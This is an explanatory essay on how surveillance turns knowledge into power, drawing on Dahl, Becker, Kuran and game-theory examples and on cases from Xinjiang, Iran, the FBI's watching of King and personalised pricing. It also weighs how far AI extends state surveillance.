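# Surveillance and power: how knowing more about others gives control over them, and what AI changes

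## What is a surveillance advantage?

Surveillance is the systematic watching of people, or of the records they leave, in order to influence or manage them. States, employers and companies all do it, for purposes ranging from stopping an epidemic to stopping a protest. A watcher has a surveillance advantage when it knows a great deal about people who know little about it. It can then often deter, outmanoeuvre or coerce them.

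The Yangs, a farming family in Jiangsu province in eastern China, have been on the losing side of a surveillance advantage for years. In April 2009 local authorities ordered them and more than 300 other families off lakefront land that developers wanted for villas, and the Yangs have been trying to get the decision reversed ever since. According to Dake Kang's Associated Press report *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* (2025), the government receives their train tickets, hotel bookings, purchases, text messages and phone calls, and more than a dozen cameras ring their house. In the past few years they have tried 20 times to reach Beijing to petition the central government. Masked men seize them, often before they have left. In February 2023 the family did get as far as the national complaints office with a letter, but police took them from their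 hotel two days later. According to criminal charges the father received in 2025, the police had spent about $37,000 on stopping the family's petitioning.

Some of this account relies on the family's word, and the provincial authorities did not answer the reporter's questions. Kang also does not trace any particular seizure to a particular record, and the officers who tail the father may account for some of the seizures. But the imbalance is clear. The police often know where the Yangs are going before they get there, while the Yangs did not know, when they first complained, that the police were installing such systems.

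Sociologist David Lyon's *Surveillance* (2022) defines surveillance as "focused, systematic and routine attention to personal details" for the sake of influence, management, protection or direction. The word "attention" is deliberately broader than looking. It includes listening, and also a computer compiling a profile from someone's shopping without any human operator having that person in mind. The definition is neutral about motive, so it also includes a health agency following an outbreak. Spying is narrower because it always involves secrecy and implies an enemy, whereas much surveillance is open. London's Metropolitan Police, founded in 1829, for example, patrolled partly to be visible.

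Economists use the term information asymmetry when one party knows something relevant that the other does not, as when a used-car seller knows that the car is bad. *Information Asymmetry and Power in a Surveillance Society* (Lightfoot and Wisniewski, 2014) extends the idea from markets to politics and organisations. In one of its cases, senior managers monitored the email of junior staff but made their own crucial decisions in undocumented face-to-face meetings. Junior staff who tried to do the same soon got a polite request to recap the discussion in writing. The managers' advantage came from both what they could see and what they could keep hidden, and a party can widen the gap by improving either. If two rivals watch each other equally well, neither has a surveillance advantage.

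### Power, and why data is not yet power

In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl proposed a definition that is still useful: A has power over B to the extent that A can make B do something B would not otherwise do. Someone who stands on a street corner and commands drivers to keep right has no power over them, even though they all keep right, because they would have done so anyway. A policeman who stands in the junction and sends the same drivers left does have power over them.

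Dahl turned this into a measure. Let *w* be something A can do and *x* a response from B. Then the amount of A's power is

M = P(B does *x*, given that A does *w*) − P(B does *x*, given that A does not do *w*).

In one of Robert Dahl's invented examples, the Senate votes for higher taxes with probability 0.4 if the president appeals for them on television, and with probability 0.1 if he does not. The president's power over that vote, by that means, is the difference, 0.3. When the two probabilities are equal, there is no power relation, however impressive the would-be influencer may look.

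One feature of this scheme that matters for surveillance is that power always concerns a particular range of responses, which Dahl calls its scope. The police seem to have a great deal of power over whether the Yangs get a hearing in Beijing but very little over whether the Yangs try, even after 20 attempts. Saying that a government "controls" its citizens is therefore incomplete without saying which of their responses it controls.

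The other is Dahl's distinction between the base of power and the means. The base is the resources A could exploit, such as a president's veto or the jobs he can hand out. Dahl calls the base inert because it changes nobody's behaviour until A employs it through some means, such as a threat, a promise or outright use. A file of personal data is a base. Lightfoot and Wisniewski recall that the American, Canadian and German governments used census records during the Second World War to find people whom they then sent to internment camps in North America and concentration camps in Europe. These people's census answers had not changed, but governments now had a use for them and officers to carry it out.

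### From data to power in five steps

Going from gathering a record to changing what someone does takes several steps. Lyon mentions collection, analysis, interpretation and action. It is useful here to divide the work slightly more finely, into collecting, identifying, inferring, predicting and acting.

Collecting means gathering records such as images, messages, payments and locations. Identifying means attaching those records to a named person. Inferring means working out what they show about that person's conduct, associates or aims. A leaked platform built for the police of Zhangjiakou, a city near Beijing, shows how the three can be combined. The rights group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) recounts that Sophia Yan, a former Telegraph correspondent, found herself listed in it with her passport number, mobile number and workplace. The platform also held 78 records of her at a single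 intersection, and graphs of her relationships from which a user could work out who her associates were. Some of the data came from privately owned devices, including ski-lift cameras. The site appears to be a demonstration version, so it is better evidence of what a vendor can assemble than of what the police did with it.

Predicting means saying what a person will do next. This is fairly easy with the Yangs, because the police know who they are and what they want, and a train ticket to Beijing shows what they plan to do. It is much harder when the watcher has no particular person in mind. The political scientists Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that AI systems can confirm the identity of someone the state already suspects, but are far less reliable at picking "risky" people out of millions whom the state has no prior reason to suspect.

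Finally, acting means using the prediction, whether by arresting someone, warning an employer, buying off a leader or closing a square the night before a march. The government receives data on the Yangs more or less automatically, but it has to send men to wait for them at the station, and much of the $37,000 presumably paid for those men.

If any step is missing, the rest produce little power. In 2009, the authorities in Xinjiang, the region in western China that is home to the Uyghurs, had collected a lot of data they could barely use. Their police and data systems already ran on equipment and software from IBM, Cisco, Oracle and Microsoft, but the databases did not connect. After riots that July in which hundreds of people died, officials concluded in secret meetings that the police had missed the danger signs because they could not identify the Uyghurs whom the state regarded as separatists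 or extremists. Three engineers who worked for the regional government at the time described this to Kang. The authorities then set out to combine records from banks, railways and phone companies in one central database, and demanded information on suspects' relatives going back three generations. A connected database might not have prevented the riots, which were set off by images of a Uyghur lynched at a toy factory, and blaming bad data lets officials avoid more awkward explanations. But the lack of connection plausibly explains why the police had identified so few people despite collecting so much data.

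Iran's government gained knowledge that it could not act on effectively. After the protests of 2022, it put up AI-driven street cameras to detect women who broke the rules on covering their hair. Anastasopoulos and Lian report that women went on defying the rules in public, and that the cameras did nothing to stop millions of people from taking to the streets in all 31 provinces in January 2026. They treat this as a failure of the technology, but it looks at least as much like a failure of enforcement, because a list of offenders is of limited use to a state once there are too many to punish. The regime survived by shooting people, and the death toll may have exceeded thirty thousand. A government can coerce a population this way without knowing much about anyone in it.

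A watcher that does a step badly, rather than skipping it, can still gain power. In Xinjiang, police later used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combined their data into dossiers and flagged people for investigation. In one week of 2017 it flagged 24,412 people as suspicious, and the authorities detained most of them. One of the engineers, Nureli Abliz, told Kang that officials thought it better to seize thousands of innocent people than to let one criminal escape. The system's inferences were often poor, but it still gave the state enormous power over the region. How much accuracy a watcher needs depends on its goals and on how much it minds hurting the wrong people.

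### The panopticon and legibility

Two older ideas run through most of what people write about surveillance. They concern different things, and it is easy to blur them.

The panopticon is a design for a circular prison with cells around the edge and inspectors in the middle, hidden by blinds so that prisoners can never tell whether anyone is looking at them. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham described it in letters he wrote while visiting his brother in Russia in the 1780s. In a 1798 proposal, quoted on the web page *The Panopticon*, he wrote that this concealment creates "the sentiment of a sort of omnipresence". In the preface to his *Panopticon*, he promised "a new mode of obtaining power of mind over mind", and he thought the design would work for factories, hospitals and schools as well as prisons. The British project got as far as contracts and sites before it was finally rejected.

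The French philosopher Michel Foucault made the design famous again in *Discipline and Punish*, where he used it as a model of how modern institutions work. The prisoner, he wrote, "is seen, but he does not see". Because prisoners might be watched at any moment, they control themselves, and the inspector hardly needs to look. In terms of the five steps, Foucault's claim is that people who believe the chain is operating can be controlled even when it isn't.

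If that is right, a watcher can have more power than its data would give it. Anastasopoulos and Lian call the current version of this the "panopticon bluff". Governments and technology firms present AI as all-knowing, and citizens censor themselves well beyond the state's real capacity to monitor them. The bluff can fail once people have seen the system make enough mistakes. Lightfoot and Wisniewski point out that people discipline themselves only if they know about the surveillance, and much government surveillance is secret and untargeted, so many of those under it are unaware of it. A government should therefore advertise its cameras if it wants obedience, but hide them if it wants to uncover a conspiracy. Bentham's solution was to make the tower conspicuous and the inspector invisible, but it is not obvious how well that would work across a whole country.

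Legibility, a concept from the political scientist James C. Scott, is the extent to which a state can read its population through names, maps, registers and categories. Everyone in a village may know who farms which strip of land, but a tax collector from the capital can't tell until someone draws up a register. Scott argues that states need such simplifications to govern at all. But, as Anastasopoulos and Lian summarise him, when the wish for legibility joins with "high modernism", a confidence that experts can redesign society from above, the state imposes simplified maps on social life that conflict with local knowledge and with how people actually behave.

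The tags in the Xinjiang system give officials a crude kind of legibility. Officials can count and sort people by tags such as "studied abroad" and "went on pilgrimage", but the tags leave out nearly everything that would help them judge whether a person is dangerous. The platform flagged Parida Qabylqai, a hospital pharmacist, for visiting her parents in Kazakhstan. Her boss knew her and at first thought the flag was a mistake, but she was sent to a camp.

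A panopticon works only as long as people believe that someone may be watching them. Legibility depends instead on the watcher's records, and it fails when the records no longer match the people they describe, though officials may go on trusting them for years afterward.

### Three claims in dispute

Most arguments about surveillance and power depend on three claims, and it is possible to accept one and reject another.

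One claim is that knowing more about people gives control over them. Formal models of informed and uninformed players describe when it should. Researchers investigate whether it does by studying chilling effects, in which people give up lawful speech or action because they think someone may be watching. The Yangs' persistence is a small piece of evidence that the answer depends on the behaviour.

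People also often say that autocracies gain the most from a surveillance advantage. Their police face fewer obstacles when acting on what they know. In June 2015 a Chinese judge ruled that the seizure of the Yangs' land was illegal. Within weeks police had rounded up hundreds of human rights lawyers across the country, and the authorities told the family that the judgment would not stand. But frightened citizens hide what they think, and local officials adjust the numbers they report to their superiors, so an autocrat may have worse information than the size of his surveillance apparatus suggests.

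The newest claim is that AI enlarges the advantage. Collecting information has been cheap for some time, but there have been too few people to analyse it. The Argument, an American magazine, says AI can do the analysis as well. It cites Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote that information once too voluminous to sort through could now be "transcribed, interpreted, and triangulated". On this view, AI makes a government's existing surveillance more powerful even if the government never installs another camera. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI helps to find known people and sort leads for human review. But they deny that it can predict reliably across a whole population, because real dissidents are rare and people change their behaviour once they learn what the system looks for. They do not expect better models to remove either problem.

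## How does knowing more about people give power over them?

The police usually beat the Yangs because they know when the family is setting out. Knowledge also gives power in other ways, which fail for different reasons. Small made-up games show the differences more clearly than most real cases, because a real police force has records, officers and prisons all at once, so their effects are hard to separate.

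### Anticipation

In matching pennies, two players each put down a coin at the same time. One player, the matcher, wins one unit from the other if the coins show the same side and loses one unit if they differ. If neither can predict the other's choice, each does best by choosing at random, and on average neither comes out ahead.

Now give the matcher a glimpse of the other coin, and suppose that what she thinks she sees is right with probability *q*, where *q* is at least one half. She plays whatever she saw. She wins with probability *q* and loses with probability 1 − *q*, so her average earnings per round are

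*q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1.

When the glimpse is right only half the time (*q* = 0.5), it is worthless. At *q* = 0.75 she earns an average of 0.5 units a round, and at *q* = 1 she earns one unit every round. A watcher who is wrong a quarter of the time therefore earns half as much as one who is never wrong, which is one reason mediocre surveillance can be worth paying for.

The other player's options depend on where her information comes from. If she sees the coin itself, randomising doesn't help him, because she sees the result of a toss as well as she sees a deliberate choice. If she is only predicting his moves, having noticed that he plays heads three times out of four, she can always play heads, be right 75% of the time and again earn 0.5 a round. He can defend against this completely by tossing the coin. His past moves then don't help her predict the next one, and her average winnings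 fall to zero.

A train ticket is more like a glimpse of the coin, because it would show the police the Yangs' travel date even if they had drawn lots for it. To hide the date, they would need a way of travelling that leaves no record. But if a smuggler's pursuers know only last year's routes, varying them does protect the smuggler. Randomising also means giving up more in life than in the game, where heads and tails are equally good. Someone who wants to hand a letter to an office in Beijing has to go there, so they can't leave the destination to chance.

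Matching pennies also leaves out the option of refusing to play. American law lets senior managers and large shareholders trade their own company's shares, provided they report the trades and hold no important non-public information. Lightfoot and Wisniewski cite research showing that, even on these reported trades, the insiders with access to the most valuable information beat the market by the most. Dealers who suspect that insiders are trading protect themselves by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices. Everyone who trades pays for that gap, and some people stop trading. In theory the gap can widen until nobody trades, and then the insiders' knowledge earns them nothing. Few people can stop dealing with their government in this way.

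### Deterrence

A watcher who anticipates people responds to what they do. A watcher who deters them changes what they do in the first place. Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay he first published in 1968, treated breaking the law as a choice like any other. A person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what he could get from spending his time and resources on something else. Becker wrote that expected utility as

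*p*·*U*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*)·*U*(*Y*),

where *Y* is the gain from the offence, in money and satisfaction together, *f* is the punishment, *p* is the probability of conviction and *U* is the value the offender puts on each result. For someone indifferent to risk this reduces to *Y* − *pf*, and the rule holds when *pf* is greater than *Y*. If breaking the rule brings a gain of 100 and the penalty is 1,000, the probability has to exceed 10%. In this version the offender keeps the gain even when caught. If the police also confiscate it, the threshold falls slightly, to 100/1,100, or about 9%.

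Surveillance raises *p*, the probability of being caught. Raising it from 5% to 15% is enough to deter this offender, so raising it further to 50% has no added effect on him. When people have different amounts to gain from offending, each increase deters a few more of them, and those with the most to gain are deterred last.

A government could instead leave *p* at 5% and raise the penalty above 2,000. Becker pointed out that this is tempting because catching and convicting people takes police, judges and juries. He thought it might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished offenders so harshly while catching so few. But better technology makes detection cheaper, and his 1968 examples already included wiretapping and "computer control". Wages made up 85–90% of American police costs at the time, so a machine that did an officer's watching would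 have cut the largest item in the budget.

Judges have long believed that certainty of detection deters crime more than severity of punishment. Becker cites early statistical work by Smigel and Ehrlich on seven serious crimes across the American states, which found that a higher chance of conviction and a heavier punishment were both associated with less crime, and that the chance of conviction usually mattered more. This is weak evidence of deterrence, because where there is a lot of crime, the police may be too busy to solve much of it, which would produce the same pattern even if nobody were deterred.

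The simple formula also ignores innocent people whom the state punishes. Suppose the police punish 30% of those who break a rule, but their records are so bad that they also punish 25% of those who obey it. Obedience then lowers a person's risk by only five percentage points. With a penalty of 1,000, that reduction is worth 50, which is less than the gain of 100 from breaking the rule. The rule therefore fails to deter people, even though the chance of punishment for breaking it is three times the 10% threshold. Deterrence depends on the difference between what happens to people who break the rule and what happens to people who keep it, and Dahl's measure of power has the same form. Detaining thousands of people on poor evidence, as the police did in Xinjiang, is therefore a bad way to discourage any particular act. It may still work for locking up anyone who might act, or for frightening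 people away from everything that looks remotely like what the system flags.

### Extraction

A watcher can also profit from what it knows without threatening anyone. Suppose a seller has a good that costs nothing to produce, and five people want one each. They value it at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2. If the seller has to set a single price, these are the possibilities:

| Price | Buyers | Seller earns | Buyers keep |
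|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 8 | 2 | 16 | 2 |
| 6 | 3 | 18 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 12 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |

A seller who charges everyone the same price chooses 6 and earns 18. The three people who buy gain 6 in total, and the other two go without. A seller who knows the most each person would pay charges them 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, earns 30, and leaves the buyers no gain. All five people now buy, so in one sense the market works better, but the buyers have lost the 6 they gained only because the seller didn't know what each of them would pay.

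*The Limits of Price Discrimination* (Bergemann, Brooks and Morris, 2013) shows that buyers do not always do worse when a seller knows more about them. The paper considers every way of sorting buyers into groups and letting the seller set a price for each group. Only three limits apply. Buyers cannot end up below zero, since they can refuse to buy. The seller cannot earn less than he would from a single price, since he could charge that price to every group. And the two sides together cannot get more than the good is worth to everyone. Any division within those limits is possible under some way of sorting. With values spread as in the example, buyers could end up with anything from 0 to 12 for every 30 of total value.

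An example with 75 buyers, 15 at each of the five values, shows how the buyers could get 12. At a single price of 6, the seller earns 270 and the buyers keep 90. Someone then sorts the buyers into the following groups and tells the seller only which group each buyer is in.

| Who is in the group | Price | Seller earns | Buyers keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 who value it at 2, and 3 from each higher value | 2 | 54 | 60 |
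| 12 who value it at 4, and 8 each at 6, 8 and 10 | 4 | 144 | 96 |
| 4 each at 6, 8 and 10 | 6 | 72 | 24 |

The seller still earns 270, but the buyers now keep 180. In the cheapest group, he could charge 6 and sell to only nine people, but he would earn 54, the same as if he charged 2. So he is willing to charge 2, and the few high-value buyers in the group get a bargain. The middle group works the same way. *A Note on ‘The Limits of Price Discrimination’* (Kuwahara, 2026) later corrected a side claim about whether schemes with random prices always have an equivalent with one fixed price per group, and proposed a new definition to repair it.

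Lightfoot and Wisniewski conclude from the economics of information that asymmetry has "inevitably detrimental" outcomes. The example of the 75 buyers shows that this is too strong, since they did well when the only change was that the seller learned more. This was because someone else decided what the seller would learn, and stopped early. A seller who could look inside the groups would keep learning until he was taking all 450. Bergemann and his co-authors also note that buyers would have reason to hide their values even from a well-meaning intermediary, because people with the same value have to be put in different groups at different prices.

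We therefore need data to tell whether a real case of personalised pricing helped or hurt buyers. If every price falls, buyers gain, but usually some prices rise and others fall. *Price Discrimination and Revealed Consumer Welfare* (Thereze and Vaidya, 2026) shows how to calculate the largest and smallest change in buyers' welfare that fits the prices and quantities sold before and after the seller personalised its prices. If both figures are above zero, buyers gained, and if both are below, they lost. A regulator could do this without knowing what the seller knew, but would have to assume that there is only one seller, that it maximises revenue, and that buyers' tastes stayed the same.

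Regulators know more about what firms can do with personal data than about what they have done. In January 2025, staff at the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, published early findings on "surveillance pricing", the use of personal data to set prices. Retailers can tailor prices by tracking people's mouse movements and the goods they leave in online baskets. The agency's chair, Lina Khan, said that retailers frequently used personal information in this way. But The Record noted that the findings did not make clear how extensively each of the six companies in the study profiled people, and that one example, of a new parent who sees higher prices for baby products, was hypothetical.

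In August 2026 the FTC proposed a policy that would require sellers to disclose personalised prices wherever shoppers reasonably expect everyone to see the same price. It admitted that Congress had not given it the power to ban personalised pricing in all circumstances. Mondaq's *All Eyes On Personalized Pricing* reports that the agency also said the limited research so far suggests consumers are less likely to benefit as the methods grow more sophisticated. That would fit the example, in which the buyers' gains disappear as the groups shrink towards single people. The five buyers in the example faced a monopolist, but if there were a rival shop, the person who sees a price of 10 could leave. Disclosure matters because buyers who don't know that a price is personal have no reason to look for another seller, according to the summary of the agency's reasoning in Global Advertising Lawyers Alliance's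 *FTC Targets Undisclosed Personalized Pricing Practices* (2026). Some legislators want an outright ban. New York's city council approved one in November 2026, and Law360's *NYC Becomes 2nd City To Ban Data-Driven Pricing* reports that New York was the second American city to do so.

### Leverage over individuals

Neil Richards argues in *The Dangers of Surveillance* (2013) that lawyers have been vague about what is wrong with being watched. One harm he identifies is that surveillance gives the watcher power over the person being watched, including the power to blackmail them.

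His main example is the FBI's surveillance of Martin Luther King. The bureau tapped King's home telephone from October 1963 until mid-1965 and has acknowledged hiding microphones in his hotel rooms 16 times. According to an internal memo, the purpose was to collect material on his private life to "completely discredit" him. The agents found evidence that he was unfaithful to his wife. But King went on leading the civil rights movement, so in this case the FBI didn't get what it wanted, even with very damaging knowledge.

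Simple arithmetic suggests some reasons why blackmail can fail. Suppose a victim rates the harm of exposure at 1,000 and the harm of obeying the blackmailer at 300. He expects an 80% chance of exposure if he refuses, but still a 60% chance if he obeys, because the blackmailer would keep the tapes. Obeying reduces his expected harm from exposure by only 200, so he does better to refuse. As with deterrence, the power comes from the gap between what the victim expects if he refuses and what he expects if he obeys. The victim must believe that the blackmailer will carry out the threat if refused and keep quiet if obeyed. It also matters what the victim would have to give up, which for King was his life's work.

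Surveillance can enable selective enforcement even when no official is corrupt. Richards points out that secret surveillance often turns up offences unrelated to its purpose. In one case, agents listening to a terrorism suspect recorded him murdering his daughter. Most of what such surveillance finds is far less serious, such as a false expense claim or unpaid tax. An official who knows of many small offences but has the resources to pursue only a few can prosecute critics and leave everyone else alone. Each prosecution may still be justified on its own facts. Wider surveillance is more likely to have recorded an offence by any given critic, which is an argument for limiting its breadth. *Addressing the Harm of Total Surveillance*, a published reply to Richards, recommends that judges and legislators do so.

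The files can also outlast the government that collected them. Most formerly communist states in Eastern Europe passed strict laws on access to secret police records, mainly to stop people from blackmailing political candidates. But Richards quotes the scholar Maria Los, who found that the files "are routinely turned into a weapon in political struggles." So a government that collects records responsibly cannot promise that its successors will use them responsibly.

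In Libya, Muammar Gaddafi's government intercepted internet and telephone traffic with the help of Western firms and used what it learned to blackmail dissidents into silence. According to Richards, the government found this easier than violence. He says the regime's fall in 2011 does not diminish the threat. That is true for the dissidents who went quiet, but silencing known critics did not save the government from an uprising and foreign air strikes.

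Persuasion is gentler than blackmail, and the person being persuaded may never notice it. The American retailer Target worked out that customers who began to buy unscented lotion and magnesium supplements were probably pregnant, and sent them coupons. New parents are valuable to retailers because their shopping habits are briefly open to change. One of the company's analysts said that if it could identify women in the second trimester, there was a good chance it could "capture them for years". The case shows how knowing when people are open to change could help a persuader, whether a shop or a government deciding whom to win over with benefits. It does not establish Richards's view that persuasion can be even more effective than blackmail, because it describes only what the company hoped to gain, and a woman who uses a coupon for nappies she was going to buy anyway has lost little. Whether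 AI systems are good at changing people's minds is a separate question, which experiments have now tested.

### Employers, platforms and states

Employers use all of these mechanisms. Their usual penalty is dismissal, which makes a worker lose the difference in value between this job and his next one. Suppose a worker values an unauthorised hour off at 100 and would lose 1,000 if dismissed. To deter him, the employer has to catch him more than one time in ten. If he could start an equally good job tomorrow, he would lose almost nothing by being dismissed, and no amount of monitoring would deter him. Monitoring should therefore give employers the most power over people with few alternatives.

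Employers can use surveillance to extract more work. If a manager sees that a warehouse packer can fill 120 boxes an hour, he can make 120 the quota. The packer then gains nothing from being quick, just as buyers gain nothing from trading with a fully informed seller. If she expects this, she will pack 100 an hour while she is being measured, and the manager's records will understate what she can do. Selective enforcement is even easier. A year of almost anyone's messages would contain some breach of company policy, so an employer who keeps them all can search for one when he wants to fire someone.

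The best-known account of how online platforms gain this power is Shoshana Zuboff's book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, which gave their business model its name. She argues that platforms collect far more data about people than they need to run their services, use it to predict behaviour, and sell the predictions to advertisers and others who want to influence what people do. *Notes from the New Frontier of Power* calls the owners of these firms "information oligarchs" and credits them with "infinite knowledge about people and society" and with methods of shaping behaviour on a large scale. Zuboff also warns of a "fusion scenario", in which the companies put their data at the service of the state and the state protects them from regulation in return. This is the most worrying part of her account, because the state could use that data to arrest people, which companies normally can't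 do.

The claim of "infinite knowledge" is exaggerated, and companies can profit without it. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How AI and surveillance capitalism are undermining democracy* (2025), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who directs a university centre on responsible technology, points out that a prediction about a person means that the person belongs to a class of people who behave in a certain way on average. The average is enough for an advertiser. A player of matching pennies who guesses right 51% of the time gains an average of 0.02 pennies a round, which adds up to 20,000 pennies over a million rounds. Similarly, a platform can profit from a tiny edge over a great many people while having almost no control over any one of them. Venkatasubramanian also says that prediction becomes powerful and lucrative when the predictor controls what happens next. For example, a bank that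 forecasts who will default also decides who gets the loan. Platforms choose what appears on the screen, and much of the influence that Zuboff describes may come from that control more than from how much they know about each person.

States can have the same kind of position relative to one another. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argue that global networks for money and data tend to run through a few hubs, and that a state with legal authority over a hub can read what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). Banks around the world use SWIFT, a messaging service based in Belgium, to tell one another about payments. After the attacks of September 2001, the American government obtained data from SWIFT to trace the financing of terrorism, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected many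 Iranian banks under European sanctions that the United States had pressed for. A government that reads the messages can learn whom it would hurt by cutting off access, but this knowledge is of limited use unless it can threaten to do so. China and Russia have responded by building their own payment messaging systems, a slow and expensive way to avoid depending on SWIFT.

### When knowing more does not help

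A theorem that the statistician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s seems to favour the watcher. Blackwell considered one source of information, A, more informative than another, B, if someone who had A could reproduce B by adding random noise. He proved that a person making a decision alone will then do at least as well with A as with B, whatever the person wants, because anyone who has A can add the noise or ignore the information altogether. Thereze and Vaidya use this result when they require that a seller who can sort his customers earns at least as much as he did before he could sort them.

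The theorem assumes that the person knows how reliable the information is. Officials who treat a 60% accurate system as 95% accurate can do worse than officials with no system. The theorem also assumes that nobody else changes their behaviour in response, which is often false in dealings between people.

In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other. If one swerves and the other doesn't, the one who swerves loses 1 and the other gains 1. If both swerve, neither gains or loses. If neither swerves, they crash and each loses 10. Suppose neither can see what the other is about to do. In the one equilibrium that treats them alike, each drives straight one time in ten, and each loses 0.1 on average.

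Now suppose one driver can see the other's move in time to react. If the other driver doesn't know this, then nine times out of ten he sees her about to swerve, drives straight and gains 1. One time in ten he has to swerve and loses 1, so he gains 0.8 on average. But if she does know, she can pull off her steering wheel and throw it out of the window where he can see it. He must then either swerve and lose 1 or crash and lose 10, so he swerves. When neither driver can see the other's move, he loses 0.1 on average, so being able to see her move leaves him 0.9 better off if she doesn't know about it and 0.9 worse off if she does.

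The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a person can gain by giving up options in full view of an opponent, and also by being unable to receive threats. For example, a demonstrator who has left her phone at home can't be deterred by a text message warning her to stay away. Someone who might face threats may be better off out of reach, provided that whoever would make them knows it.

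A government that advertises its surveillance has some of the same disadvantages. It can leave an offence unpunished without anybody drawing conclusions if it has not seen it. But once it has told people that its cameras see everything, each offence it ignores shows that it is unwilling or unable to act, which is roughly what happened with Iran's rules on head coverings. Its opponents can also announce, knowing it will hear, that they will march on a certain day whatever happens, leaving officials to decide whether to confront them. This is dangerous when the government has little reluctance about violent confrontation, as Iranians discovered in January 2026.

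Knowledge gives control over people only under certain conditions. The watcher must be able to act on what it learns, in time and with the resources it has. It must treat people differently depending on whether they obey, so it needs records good enough to tell who obeyed, and it must refrain from punishing those who did. The people it watches must have something to lose and no easy way to leave, hide or act at random. Anticipation and extraction work best when people don't know they are being watched or can't respond, while deterrence and blackmail require that people know about the watching and believe what the watcher says it will do.

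The police have stopped the Yangs only by anticipating their trips. The family keeps setting out even though the police almost always catch them, which suggests that they want a hearing in Beijing enough to accept the punishments they have faced so far. In Becker's terms, the chance of detection is already close to its maximum, so the authorities can deter them only by raising the penalty, as the criminal charges against the father may do.

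## Why do authoritarian regimes favour surveillance?

The Yangs are unusually easy to watch because they tell the government exactly what they want. Most people who dislike an authoritarian government keep quiet, and the more they fear it, the less its ruler can learn by listening to them. Such rulers favour surveillance partly because it reveals some of what people are afraid to say.

In late 1989 Nicolae Ceaușescu, Romania's communist ruler, gave a speech from a balcony in Bucharest condemning unrest in the city of Timișoara. Party officials had assembled the crowd, and tens of thousands of people had cheered him in the same square in 1968. This time people jeered, and he was dead within four days. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, point out that he seems to have had no idea how unpopular he was, even though he ran a repressive state.

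### Why silence misleads everyone

Preference falsification means publicly stating views one does not hold, because it is dangerous to express one's real views. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) argues that people who come to dislike their government tend to hide it while the opposition seems weak. A government can therefore look unshakeable and then lose its support when the opposition appears to grow slightly, even if a trivial event caused the change.

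A made-up example shows how small a change can start a mass protest. Ten people all dislike the government, and each will protest once enough others do. One will protest alone, two need to see two others protesting first, and the remaining seven need to see three, four, five, six, seven, eight and nine. The first man goes out, nobody joins him, and the government sees one troublemaker among ten citizens. Then the police beat up a cousin of one of the two people who need to see two others, and she now needs to see only one. She joins the first man. The other person who needed to see two now joins them, followed by the person who needed three, and so on until all ten are protesting.

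If people had answered an opinion poll honestly the day before the revolt, it would have found ten opponents of the government, but not that they were about to revolt. The pollster would have had to ask each of them what they would do if others revolted first, and they might not have known. In *Now out of Never* (1991), Kuran used this reasoning to explain the revolutions of 1989. By hiding their dislike of communist rule, East Europeans misled everyone, including themselves, about whether an uprising could succeed. This gave governments they despised an "aura of invincibility".

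So silence both protected those governments and misled them. Xu Xu's *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2020) separates the two effects. The ruler has a vertical information problem, because he does not know which citizens oppose him or how strongly. The citizens have a horizontal one, because they do not know how many others share their views, so they struggle to coordinate. A ruler wants to find out who opposes him without letting his opponents find out how many they are.

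A free press and contested elections are useful sources of information for democratic leaders but unattractive ones for a dictator. If a newspaper reports that people hate him, everyone else learns it too, whereas only the people he chooses can read a secret file. An election also shows only how many people oppose him, while his police want to know who they are.

Rulers had private ways to learn about discontent long before they had computers. Martin Dimitrov's *Dictatorship and Information* describes how communist regimes used the party, state security and internal journalism to gauge discontent among both the elite and the public, according to a summary by the National Committee on US-China Relations. China now also tolerates many online complaints. In *How the Dictator's Digital Dilemma Constrains Leaders' Choices*, Steven Feldstein says this gives people an outlet and lets the government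 respond to some grievances, while the authorities use the complaints to track dissent. But online complaints show what makes people angry better than they show who would act on that anger, and the most frightened people still say nothing.

### The dictator's dilemma

Frightened subjects avoid saying anything the ruler might dislike, so he knows less about what they think and has more reason to feel insecure. This problem is best known as the dictator's dilemma, a name given by the economist Ronald Wintrobe. In *How to understand, and deal with dictatorship*, Wintrobe (2001) concluded that repression alone cannot keep a dictator in power. Successful dictators also win the loyalty of some groups while repressing others.

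Gehlbach and colleagues accept that repression costs a ruler information, but they question whether it always leaves him less secure. A ruler with a large security apparatus can also stop an uprising more cheaply, since the men are already on the payroll. In their model the ruler is either popular or unpopular, and neither he nor the opposition knows which. Both see a public signal, such as the behaviour of a crowd. A popular ruler always gets cheers. An unpopular one gets them with probability *q*, which rises with repression. If the chance that he is popular was *p* to begin with, then after he hears cheers it is

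*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*).

The ruler can then mobilise his forces, which is expensive but guarantees that he survives. If he does not, the opposition decides whether to challenge him, and a challenge succeeds only if he is unpopular.

Suppose that *p* is 40% and that staying in power is worth 1 to the ruler. Taking power is worth 1 to the opposition too, and a challenge costs it 0.2, so it challenges an unprotected ruler when it thinks the chance that he is unpopular is above 20%. With some invented values for *q* and the cost of mobilising, this is what happens after the crowd cheers:

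| Repression | *q* | Chance he is popular | Cost of mobilising | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 10% | 87% | 0.9 | He does nothing, and nobody challenges him |
| Moderate | 50% | 57% | 0.6 | He does nothing, and the opposition challenges him |
| Heavy | 90% | 43% | 0.2 | He mobilises every time |

A lightly repressive ruler and his opponents can both believe the cheers. A heavily repressive ruler learns almost nothing from them, but he can act as though everyone hated him. A ruler in between is worst off. Mobilising would leave him with a payoff of only 0.4, so he gambles on a 57% chance that the crowd is sincere. Ceaușescu may have lost a gamble of this kind.

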